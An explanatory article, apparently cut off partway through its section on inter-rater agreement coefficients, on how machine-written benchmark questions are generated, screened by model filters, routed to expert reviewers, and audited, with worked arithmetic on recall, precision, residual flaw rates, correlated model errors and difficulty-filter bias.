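# Expert Review of AI-Generated Benchmark Questions: Two-Stage Screening and Its Quality Control

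## How machine-written test questions are made, screened and reviewed

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, the answer counted as correct (the answer key), and any passage, table or picture that goes with them. In the simplest case, a system's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. If the key is wrong, systems that answer correctly lose the point and systems that make the same mistake as the key gain it.

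People used to write benchmark questions by hand or copy them from exams. Many benchmark builders now have a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, write them instead. Some of these questions are bad, so other models screen them, and human experts then judge some or all of those that remain. The model that writes the questions is called the generator, and the model or group of models that screens them is called the screening model or filter.

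### Where the practice came from

Using models to write test questions goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. The work included 24,500 multiple-choice questions from the AI company Anthropic that tested a model's inclinations, such as whether it seeks power, rather than its knowledge. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. A model wrote the rest, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) spot-checked them. One call to the model produced a question, and a separate call identified the option that showed the behaviour being tested, which became the answer key.

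The appeal of machine-written test questions was speed. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), models produced an evaluation in minutes, while people needed days or months. One hand-made test of social bias took its developers about two person-years. But the company still relied on people to verify the generated questions, and their checks could be unreliable. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), five crowdworkers rated each generated scenario. Their ratings were poor enough that the researchers also tried using models to check the scenarios. They trained a version of GPT-3 on the crowdworkers' verdicts, but it did badly, probably because it had few training examples, most of them noisy.

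*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 research training programme, found wrong answer keys, missing options and stray text in Anthropic's 2022 questions. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written power-seeking questions and 88% of the machine-written ones. At least one of the two sets was therefore a poor measure of power-seeking. It was not obvious which, because the human-written questions also had faults and a model that graded both sets for quality rated the machine-written ones higher.

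Benchmark builders today give several reasons for generating items anyway, including lower cost. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, cost $0.31 in model fees per accepted item, or about $54 for all 173, not counting anyone's reading time.

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Researchers call this contamination. To reduce the risk, *AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from 2025 research papers, which the models under test were less likely to have seen. This protection lasts only until new models train on those papers too.

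Models also write questions for subjects that have no existing test. For *TSNBench*, Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues (2026) wanted to test knowledge of Time-Sensitive Networking, a family of standards for networks that must deliver messages within a guaranteed time, as in cars and aircraft. They found no open dataset, so they had models write questions from 83 research papers. Small languages often lack tests too. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) covers the foundations of early reading, and its pipeline can be adapted to a new language by replacing the source documents and revising the language-specific parts of the prompts. Experts are reserved for the final review.

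### The path of one item

In this invented example, someone building a benchmark on beekeeping starts from a source document about a field trial in northern Germany. The trial tested oxalic acid against the varroa mite, a parasite of honeybees. The researchers treated colonies in March, June, September or December, and the colonies treated in December lost by far the most mites. The acid does not reach mites under the wax caps of brood cells, and these colonies had no brood in December.

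The generator receives the article and writes the question "In which month is oxalic acid most effective against varroa mites?" It lists four months as options and marks December as correct.

In practice, generators usually get more guidance than the article alone. For the life-sciences benchmark *LG-Bench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had a model extract concepts and their relations from each paper and assign each concept a level on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of thinking from recall to the more demanding. Debnath and colleagues supplied a list of technical terms that experts had checked. They also rotated the papers among three generators from different model families, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate, and shuffled the answer options, because a generator may place the correct answer in certain positions more often than in others.

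A screening model then checks each question, which it can do in two ways. It can judge the question against a list of criteria. For *MoveBench*, a fitness coaching benchmark, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) used a list that includes the clarity of the question, the correctness and uniqueness of the reference answer, scientific validity and safety. The screening model can also try to answer the question itself. Liao and colleagues generated questions about diagrams in research papers and had one model answer them from the diagram alone. When it failed, a stronger model tried again with access to the paper's text. If that model also failed, they removed the question because the generator had probably made it up.

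The filter does not flag the beekeeping item as probably flawed under either treatment. The article supports December, and a model that answers without the article also picks December, since that is the usual advice in northern Europe.

The routing rule then decides whether the item is discarded, accepted without expert review or sent to experts. Suppose it goes to two beekeepers. The one from Denmark accepts it, but the one from New Zealand rejects it because December is early summer there and the hives are full of brood. Real experts often have more options than accepting or rejecting. TSNBench's reviewers could accept, revise or reject an item, or mark it as doubtful and pass it to the other reviewers. Questions on which they reached no consensus were removed.

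Adjudication settles disagreements about an item. *LongSocialBench* (2026) has a clear procedure for this, though people, not models, wrote its items. A third reviewer re-checks the evidence and whether only one option fits, then confirms the item, removes it or requires a revision. A revised item goes through independent verification again, in which a contributor who has not seen the key answers it from scratch. In the beekeeping case, the adjudicator sees that the question was not meant to test the month and rewrites it as "Why does oxalic acid kill more mites in a colony without brood?" A new reader's answer matches the key, so the item goes into the release.

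### Three routing rules

Routing rules come in three basic designs, which differ in what happens to the two piles that a filter makes.

One approach is to discard every question the filter flags and accept the rest unread. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), a method for building tests of document search, applies this rule strictly. A screening model gives each generated question a separate pass or fail on five criteria, and a single fail removes the question. No expert reviews the remaining questions before they enter the benchmark, although people did check a sample of the filter's verdicts. This approach loses good questions and lets in every flaw the filter misses.

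**One approach is to send only flagged questions to experts and accept the rest without expert review.** *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) mainly used this rule for a petroleum engineering benchmark. It first removed questions with low quality scores, then had several models answer each remaining multiple-choice and true/false question. Questions the models consistently got wrong went to a panel of specialists, and the others entered the question bank directly. The questions came from exams and textbooks, but the rule works the same way on generated ones. Experts can save good questions that were wrongly flagged, but they never see flaws that the models miss.

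Some pipelines discard the flagged items and have experts read the rest. Li and colleagues' pipeline for MoveBench automatically rejected any question rated moderate or high risk, and domain experts then approved, revised or rejected each remaining one. Liao and colleagues also discarded flagged items and had experts review the rest after their two rounds of model answers. This approach gives experts the most to read and a chance to catch flaws that the filter missed, but they never see the good items it discarded.

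Many pipelines combine these methods. The LG-Bench pipeline rejected some items outright, and experts read the remaining flagged items plus a random sample of the unflagged ones, so many items entered the benchmark without an expert reading them. TSNBench used no model filter, and its experts judged every item. "Expert-reviewed" can therefore mean that experts read every item or only a sample.

### What can be wrong with an item

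A flaw is a defect that makes a question unfit for use. A program can find flaws that are mechanical enough, but finding the rest requires someone who knows the field.

Duplication is the easiest flaw to screen for automatically. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) turned each question-answer pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and dropped any pair whose embedding was too close to another's. Expert review adds little here, except when two questions share a topic but test different things.

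Questions generated from documents often depend on context that the system being tested can't see. The generator has the article, so it writes "the study" or "the second group" without explaining what these refer to. A screening model can catch obvious cases if it reads the question without the source, but it can miss subtler ones. It missed the beekeeping question, which never mentioned the trial but depended on where the trial took place. One of Sun and colleagues' sample questions asks what experimental evidence shows that the clearance of a certain protein complex depends on the protein p62, without naming any experiment. The answer options probably make this borderline question answerable.

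An item can be trivial because it is too easy or because its options give the answer away. Builders can test for both by having models attempt the item with or without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses model judges to flag such giveaways, along with grammatical errors and questions that already appear online. Some builders also apply a difficulty filter, which removes items that models answer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with a screening method that treats a correct answer as a sign that the item is sound.

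A model can catch some wrong answer keys by comparing them with the source. This is useful because answers that the source did not sufficiently support were among the common faults that two annotators found in generated questions for *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge. The comparison does not help when the source itself is mistaken or out of date. Answers with technical errors can also look correct. In a random sample of machine-learning problems from *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts found three errors, each a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in the use of a theorem.

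Questions with several defensible answers are harder still to detect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines a question as ambiguous if its wording allows more than one valid reading but the key accepts only one answer. Disagreement between models and the key is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the problem. The bioengineering benchmark *BioEVAL* (2026) notes that near-universal disagreement may mean a hard question, unclear wording, a second good answer or a wrong key, and it referred such items to a panel of experts. It is worse when the screening models share the generator's mistake, because they then agree with the wrong key and the error isn't flagged.

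Irrelevance is the flaw that takes the most expertise to detect. A model can tell whether a question is about petroleum engineering, but it may not be able to tell whether a petroleum engineer needs to know the answer. Experts removed 397 items from LG-Bench after the model committee had finished. Of these, 214 were technically correct but dwelt on trivial details of the paper, 136 had topics unsuited to a test, and only 47 contained logical or factual errors. Sun and colleagues take the small number of errors as a sign that the committee had already removed most of the factual ones. They may be right, but the number could also be low because tired experts can miss factual errors.

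### Counting a filter's hits and misses

Researchers measure a filter by having people judge a sample of items it has already sorted and treating the human verdicts as the truth. Each item then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. The "positive" class is whatever the filter is meant to detect, here a flaw. Cho and Lee use this convention, and the counts below are their results for 240 generated questions that NLP (language-processing) researchers checked.

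| | People: flawed | People: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter: flagged** | true positive, a flaw caught: 61 | false positive, a good item wasted: 59 |
| **Filter: passed** | false negative, a flaw missed: 12 | true negative, a good item kept: 108 |

Recall is the share of flawed items that the filter flags:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 61 / 73, or 84%.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact flawed:

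precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 61 / 120, or 51%.

The filter caught most of the flawed questions in the sample, but about half of the questions it flagged were fine. Cho and Lee accept this because they would rather lose valid questions than keep flawed ones. The bottom row shows that 12 of the 120 questions the filter let through were flawed, a residual flaw rate of 10%.

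The recall figure depends on Cho and Lee's choice to sample equal numbers of flagged and passed questions. In practice, a filter rarely splits questions evenly. If it flagged only one question in five, with the same precision and the same rate of flaws among passed questions, its recall would be about 56%, because the missed flaws would come from a much larger set of passed questions.

*DKL* (2026) reports that a model filter removed about 71% of the ill-formed question-answer pairs that people had identified. This figure is the filter's recall, though the paper does not use that term.

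Precision and recall change meaning depending on whether good or flawed items are the positive class, and some researchers use the good ones. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), a model checked whether questions matched their database queries, and people re-checked 15 pairs that it had accepted and 15 that it had rejected. Two of the accepted pairs were bad, and seven of the rejected ones were good. The paper describes the result as a high-precision set with some loss of recall. That is right if "good" is the positive class, since precision is then 13 out of 15 (87%) and recall is 13 out of 20 (65%). If "flawed" is the positive class, the same 30 verdicts give a precision of 8 out of 15 (53%) and a recall of 8 out of 10 (80%).

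The meaning of "false positive" is also reversed in the 2023 work on cooperativeness, where it is a bad item that the checkers accepted. The table above would count that item as a false negative. The work's "FP rate" is the share of accepted items that are bad, or the residual flaw rate. The usual false positive rate instead divides false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives. A reader can convert between the two conventions with all four counts, but not with a precision figure alone.

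## The arithmetic of a filter followed by reviewers

Recall and precision describe a filter in isolation. To choose a routing rule, a benchmark builder also needs to know how many items the experts will have to read, how many good items the filter will waste and how many flaws will reach the finished benchmark. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *p*, the generator's flaw rate: the share of generated items that are flawed
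- *r*, the filter's recall: the share of flawed items that it flags
- *f*, the false-flag rate: the share of good items that it flags
- *c*, the catch rate: the share of flawed items that experts reject when they read them

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 items and 20% of them are flawed. The filter has a recall of 0.85 and falsely flags 15% of the good items. Experts catch 80% of the flawed items they review and, for simplicity, never reject a good one. These numbers are invented, and real filters can do much worse. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked 80 generated questions by hand and found six flawed ones, only three of which their judge model had identified. False flags add up when a filter applies several tests. If each of five tests (the number Cho and Lee use) independently fails 3% of good items, together they flag 14%.

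In the example, the filter sorts the items like this:

| | Flawed | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,700 | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| **Passed** | 300 | 6,800 | 7,100 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

### Load, losses and residual flaws

If the builder discards everything the filter flags and accepts the rest unread, the experts have no work and the result is:

good items lost = N(1 − p)f = 1,200

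residual flaw rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 300 / 7,100 = 4.2%

If experts read the flagged items and the rest go in unread, the benchmark loses no good items. Its flaws now come from two places, the filter's misses and the experts' misses:

items to read = N[pr + (1 − p)f] = 2,900

residual flaw rate = p(1 − rc) / [p(1 − rc) + (1 − p)] = 640 / 8,640 = 7.4%

If the builder discards the flagged items and has experts read the others, a flaw survives only if both the filter and the experts miss it:

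items to read = N[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 7,100

residual flaw rate = p(1 − r)(1 − c) / [p(1 − r)(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 60 / 6,860 = 0.9%

The table adds a fourth option, in which experts read all 10,000 items and there is no filter.

| Routing rule | Items experts read | Good items lost | Flaws left | Items released | Residual flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged, accept the rest unread | 0 | 1,200 | 300 | 7,100 | 4.2% |
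| Experts read flagged, accept the rest unread | 2,900 | 0 | 640 | 8,640 | 7.4% |
| Discard flagged, experts read the rest | 7,100 | 1,200 | 60 | 6,860 | 0.9% |
| No filter, experts read everything | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | 8,400 | 4.8% |

The 2,900 expert readings produce a benchmark with a higher share of flawed items than no readings at all, because the flagged pile is 59% flawed before anyone reads it. Experts remove 1,360 of its 1,700 flawed items and let 340 through, so the 1,540 items they approve are still 22% flawed, slightly worse than the generator's raw output. Adding these items to the unflagged pile, which is 4.2% flawed, raises the overall share of flawed items.

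Rescuing flagged items lowers the flaw rate only if the experts' catch rate is high enough:

c > 1 − f(1 − r) / [r(1 − f)]

With this filter, the experts would have to catch 96.9% of the flaws they see. The generator's flaw rate cancels out of this requirement, so a better generator wouldn't lower it. A better filter would raise it, because the flagged pile would have more flaws and the passed pile fewer. If a second expert read the 1,540 approved items and independently caught 80% of the remaining flaws, the benchmark's flaw rate would fall to 4.4% after a total of 4,440 readings, still slightly above 4.2%.

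The number of good questions matters as well as the residual flaw rate. Having experts read the flagged items yields 1,200 more good questions than discarding them, and some builders would accept a few hundred extra flawed questions in exchange.

### Costs and the best threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule for such choices: given the probability that a case belongs to each class, take the decision with the lowest expected cost. For a test item, let q be the probability that it is flawed, given the filter's output. Let M be the cost of a missed flaw, L the cost of a lost good item and H the cost of one expert reading. The expected costs are:

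- accept unread: qM
- discard: (1 − q)L
- send to an expert: H + q(1 − c)M

Without expert review, discarding an item does less expected harm than accepting it when q, the chance that the item is flawed, is above L / (L + M), where L is the harm from losing a good item and M is the harm from missing a flaw. If missing a flaw is ten times as bad as losing a good item, the builder should discard every item with more than a 9% chance of being flawed.

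When experts are available, the builder should accept an item unread if q is below H / (cM), discard it if q is above (L − H) / (L + (1 − c)M), and pay for a reading if q is in the band between. If H is too high, the band disappears and the experts should read nothing. Doctors face the same choice when they can order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor rules out the disease without testing, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing.

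In the running example the flagged pile has q = 59% and the passed pile has q = 4.2%. Which routing rule is cheapest depends on the costs, here measured in expert readings:

| Cost of a lost good item | Cost of a missed flaw | Accept unread below | Discard above | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 6.3% | 37.5% | Discard flagged, accept the rest unread |
| 4 | 50 | 2.5% | 21.4% | Discard flagged, experts read the rest |
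| 10 | 20 | 6.3% | 64.3% | Experts read flagged, accept the rest unread |

So the rule with the worst flaw rate can still be the right one if good items are expensive to replace. PetroBench, which sent mainly the flagged items to specialists, drew its questions from exams and textbooks, and a builder can't get more of those on demand. Machine-written items are cheap. Cho and Lee spent $0.22 to $0.35 in model fees on each finished question. At that price, the builder usually does better to discard a flagged item and generate another than to pay an expert to read it.

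This argument assumes that the lost items resemble the remaining ones, but they may not. Yuan and colleagues had a model rate the soundness of questions from MATH, a human-written mathematics benchmark whose items they took to be sound. The model gave harder questions lower ratings. It also wrote longer analyses of harder questions, and difficulty had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for length. Their explanation is that a longer analysis gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A filter with this bias wrongly rejects hard questions more often than easy ones, and generating replacements won't restore the balance because the same filter screens them.

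The cost of a missed flaw depends on what it does to the scores. If K is the residual flaw rate, a model's observed score is:

observed score = (1 − K) × score on sound items + K × score on flawed items

A model that answers 90% of sound items correctly and matches the answer key on 10% of flawed ones would score 89.3% on the benchmark with 0.9% flawed items and 84.1% on the one with 7.4%. If all models match the key equally often on flawed items, the flaws shrink the gaps between their scores but don't change their order. Yuan and colleagues make this assumption and conclude that incorrect items do not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. This is true for a given observed gap, but flaws make the observed gap smaller than the true one. With 7.4% flawed items, a builder needs roughly 17% more items to detect the same true gap.

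The assumption fails if one of the models makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose that model matches 60% of the wrong answer keys and a rival matches 10%. If 7.4% of the items have wrong keys, the first model gains a 3.7-point advantage from them, which can easily reverse a ranking.

Many filters score each item, and the builder sets the score at which an item is flagged. Without expert review, lowering this threshold is worthwhile as long as it removes fewer than M / L good items for each additional flaw caught, or 12.5 with the values in the table's middle row. If experts read the items that pass, catching an extra flaw with the filter is worth less, because the experts would probably have caught it anyway. The limit falls to [(1 − c)M + H] / (L − H), or 3.7 good items per flaw. The threshold should therefore be higher when experts review the passed items than when the filter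 is used alone.

These calculations require an estimate of q, and the screening model's stated confidence is a poor one. Cho and Lee describe such scores as unreliable and badly calibrated, and use rankings instead. A safer method is to have experts judge a random sample from each band of scores and use the flaw rate they find in each band.

### When the filter and the experts miss the same flaws

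The 0.9% figure assumes that experts catch 80% of the flaws that pass the filter. Those 300 flaws may also be harder than average for people to catch. If a wrong answer looks right to a screening model because the source document supports it, an expert who checks the item against the same document will probably accept it too.

With an overall catch rate still at 80%, the experts would miss 400 of the 2,000 flaws if they read every item. If those 400 include all 300 flaws that the filter missed, the experts will find none of the flaws in the 7,100 items that passed the filter, and the benchmark will still be 4.2% flawed after they have read them all.

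| Experts' catch rate on flaws the filter missed | Flaws left | Residual flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent misses) | 60 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 180 | 2.6% |
| 0% (complete overlap) | 300 | 4.2% |

A modest correlation is enough to do damage. If the filter misses a share m₁ of flaws, the experts miss a share m₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss, then the share that both miss is:

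m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With miss rates of m₁ = 0.15 and m₂ = 0.20 and no correlation between misses, both stages miss 3% of flaws, or 60. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 7.3%, or 146 flaws, and raises the residual flaw rate to 2.1%.

Overlap helps a builder who sends only the flagged items to experts. With complete overlap, only 100 of the flaws that experts miss are in the flagged pile, so the experts catch 94% of the flaws there, and the benchmark ends up 4.8% flawed instead of 7.4%. Experts may instead be especially good at catching flaws that models can't detect, such as irrelevance to the profession. In that case, reading the passed pile removes more flaws than the calculation that assumes independence predicts. A builder should therefore measure the experts' catch rate on flaws that the filter missed, since it may be higher or lower than their overall rate.

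Overlap between the generator and the screening model is easier to study, because researchers have large records of model answers. Suppose a screening model answers each question and flags the item if its answer differs from the key. It will miss a wrong key only if it makes the same mistake:

recall on wrong keys = 1 − P(screener wrong, given that the key is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

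If the screener incorrectly answers half of the items that have wrong keys and picks the generator's answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the wrong keys.

The 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and architectures. Two models from Google and the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same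 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a screening model from another company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three screeners that each miss 30% of wrong keys would all miss only 2.7% of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

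Majority votes are even riskier when a builder uses them to set the answer key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that 27 model runs returned the same wrong value on a problem about effective gravity, and 21 runs dropped the same factor on another about the density of water vapour. The researchers used the textbook's printed answers as keys wherever these existed, partly because a vote would have made such errors the official answers.

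Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since a plausible wrong option attracts every model. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares that share with the one expected from how strongly each question's wrong options attract the other models. If the screener is too similar to the generator, a builder can replace it, but if the wrong option attracts every model, the check has to come from a source or a person.

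Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that pairs of models with over 60% accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. A second screener will therefore catch some flaws the first missed, though fewer than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, used a difficulty filter to remove questions that models answered correctly. Such a filter can also keep a question whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

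Suppose 5% of keys are wrong. Models fail 95% of the items with wrong keys, because they rarely hit on the same wrong answer, and 20% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 items, 500 have wrong keys and 475 of these survive the filter. Of the 9,500 sound items, 1,900 survive. Wrong keys now make up 475 of 2,375 items, or 20%. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys at the start, a the share of wrong-key items that models fail and b the share of sound items that they fail:

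share of wrong keys among survivors = wa / [wa + (1 − w)b]

Better models raise the share of wrong keys among the surviving items. If the models fail only 5% of sound items, half of the survivors have wrong keys, and if they fail only 1%, 83% do. The number of wrong keys hardly changes, but fewer sound questions survive. When models fail 20% of sound items, experts who then catch 80% of the wrong keys leave 95 among 1,995 items. That only brings the share back to 4.8%, about where the builder started.

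Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on photographs. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, contains 50,000 pictures, and people have relabelled all of them twice, so Guo could run a difficulty filter and count the wrong labels it kept. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the pictures that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were what the builder of a hard benchmark wants: correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything that was there.

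By a calculation from Guo's figures, about a fifth of the mislabelled pictures survived the strictest filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. In the invented example, the classifiers failed nearly all of the mislabelled pictures. The enrichment depends on the ratio between the two survival rates. Each time the share of surviving pictures halved, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The error rate rose faster on some other image sets. In CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark, only 0.8% of labels were wrong, but the strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those were mislabelled. This happened because the classifiers were so accurate that they failed very few correctly labelled pictures.

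These rates come from human labels on photographs and will differ for machine-written questions, but the formula applies to both. Yuan and colleagues found a result consistent with it in generated mathematics questions. When they added two steps that corrected the answer keys, the models' error rate on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 63% to 52%. They suspect that wrong keys had made the questions look harder. The corrections may also have brought some keys into line with what models tend to answer, since one step involved weighing the original key against the generator's majority answer.

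A difficulty filter doesn't always leave a set enriched in errors. ImageNet-A's builders selected photographs that classifiers got wrong, and people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. An annotator working for Guo's study could judge 140 of 200 sampled pictures and found 10% of their labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. In AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models, 10.5% of answers were disputed, against 19.2% in the ordinary benchmark it resembles. Its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo offers these human checks only as a post hoc explanation, but both cases suggest that checking by people after a difficulty filter can undo much of the enrichment.

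Such checks don't necessarily make the benchmark easy. Guo took 5,735 pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled object according to both relabellings. Other models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the verified pictures. About half of their errors on the full set were on pictures with wrong labels.

Benchmark builders can also review the questions that every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam. The exams had 73 multiple-choice questions in all, and the check found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam. Other low-scoring questions were difficult, depended on pictures or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see. The environmental-science study went further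 before treating a failure as evidence of a limit on model ability. Its researchers excluded problems where the models' values matched the key after a change of order, sign or unit. They also excluded problems where the disagreement came from an ambiguous question or from differences between published formulas, which left three problems.

### Auditing the items nobody read

A builder who accepts the passed items unread should at least have experts check a random sample of them. If the true flaw rate in the pile is u, the chance that n random items contain no flaw is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest flaw rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

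u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If experts find no flaws in a random sample of 300 questions, the upper bound on the flaw rate is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had reported operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 1% or 2%.

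The upper bound rises to about 1.6% if the 300 sampled items include one flawed item, 2.1% if they include two, and 2.6% if they include three. When the sample is a small fraction of the pile, the size of the pile hardly matters, so reading 300 items is about as informative for a pile of 70,000 as for one of 7,100. The sample has to be random, because the first 300 items may all come from a few source documents, and flaws often cluster by document.

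The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every flaw in the sample. If they catch only 80%, a sample of 300 in which they find no flaws supports an upper bound of 1.25%. In the running example, 300 passed items would contain about 13 flaws, of which the experts would find about ten. Correcting only those ten would leave the flaws in the other 6,800 items, so the builder should have the experts read those items too or improve the filter.

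Yuan and colleagues found six flaws among 80 questions, a rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 3.5% to 15%.

### Recall from a balanced sample

Cho and Lee's 84% recall comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and passed items. Such a sample can be used to estimate precision and the residual flaw rate, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. Recall is calculated from both, and the sample gives them the wrong weights.

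In the running example, 100 flagged items would contain about 59 flaws and 100 passed items about four. Reading recall straight off the sample gives 59 / 63, or 94%, although the filter's true recall is 85%. The false-flag rate goes wrong too, and comes out at 30% instead of 15%. The correction is to scale each sample up to the size of its pile. If N₁ is the number of flagged items and N₀ the number of passed ones, and s₁ and s₀ are the flaw rates in the two samples:

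recall = N₁s₁ / (N₁s₁ + N₀s₀)

With the rounded counts this gives (2,900 × 0.59) / (2,900 × 0.59 + 7,100 × 0.04), or 86%.

Cho and Lee's figures allow their published recall to be corrected for the share of facts the filter passes. Before generating questions, their pipeline filters individual facts extracted from documents. People judged 120 rejected facts and 120 passed facts, and found 69 bad ones among the rejected and 8 among the passed. The published recall is therefore 69 / 77, or 90%. In the full collection of financial, legal and patent documents, the filter passed about 57% of the facts. Reweighting lowers recall only to 87%, because the filter split the facts almost evenly. The sampling error is larger. With only eight bad facts in the passed sample, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from 78% to 93%, even if the precision estimate is exact.

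The correction can also raise recall. If Cho and Lee's separate question filter flagged two thirds of questions in practice, and the flaw rates among flagged and unflagged questions each stayed the same, its recall would be 91% instead of the published 84%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same estimate for searches of legal documents, where "relevant" corresponds to "flawed" and "retrieved" to "flagged". Most of the difficulty in estimating recall comes from the passed pile, because it is large and its flaws are sparse. If a small sample of that pile contains no flawed items, the formula gives a recall of 100%. In the running example, a builder who checks only 30 passed items has a 27% chance of getting this result. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

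The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled from each pile, the true recall was 25% and the average estimate was 31%. The usual normal approximation gives poor intervals around such estimates. For one team in a 2009 evaluation, with an estimated recall of 78%, it gave an interval of 49% to 107%. Webber recommends drawing many plausible flaw counts for each pile based on its sample, calculating recall for each draw, and taking the middle 95% of the results. For the same team, this gives 45% to 93%.

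How to divide the experts' time depends on what the builder wants to estimate. In Webber's simulations, spending 20% of the judgments on flagged items and 80% on passed ones gave close to the narrowest intervals for recall. That split leaves few judgments for estimating precision, so a builder who cares about losing good items should spend a larger share on flagged items.

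## Measuring agreement between reviewers

The experts' catch rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing which items are really flawed. It is easier to have two or more experts judge the same items and count how often they agree. Researchers usually summarise the result with one of several coefficients. The choice matters a great deal for filtered items, because the same verdicts can score 0.26 on one coefficient and 0.95 on another.

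### Two reviewers, two verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two reviewers who accept almost everything will agree on most of them even if they never read the items.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

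kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of items that each reviewer accepts. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* uses a survey that asked 94 children twice whether they had ever smoked, once by questionnaire and once by interview. Both times, 61 said yes and 25 said no, so raw agreement was 91%. Chance would give 57%, so kappa is 0.80.

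PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% however many items the reviewers accept:

PABAK = 2Pₒ − 1

With two possible verdicts, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so one can be calculated from the other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), for example, people labelling the reasoning steps of AI agents agreed 92.6% of the time and had a mean PABAK of 0.853.

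AC1 comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, where m is the average of the two acceptance rates:

Pₑ = 2m(1 − m)

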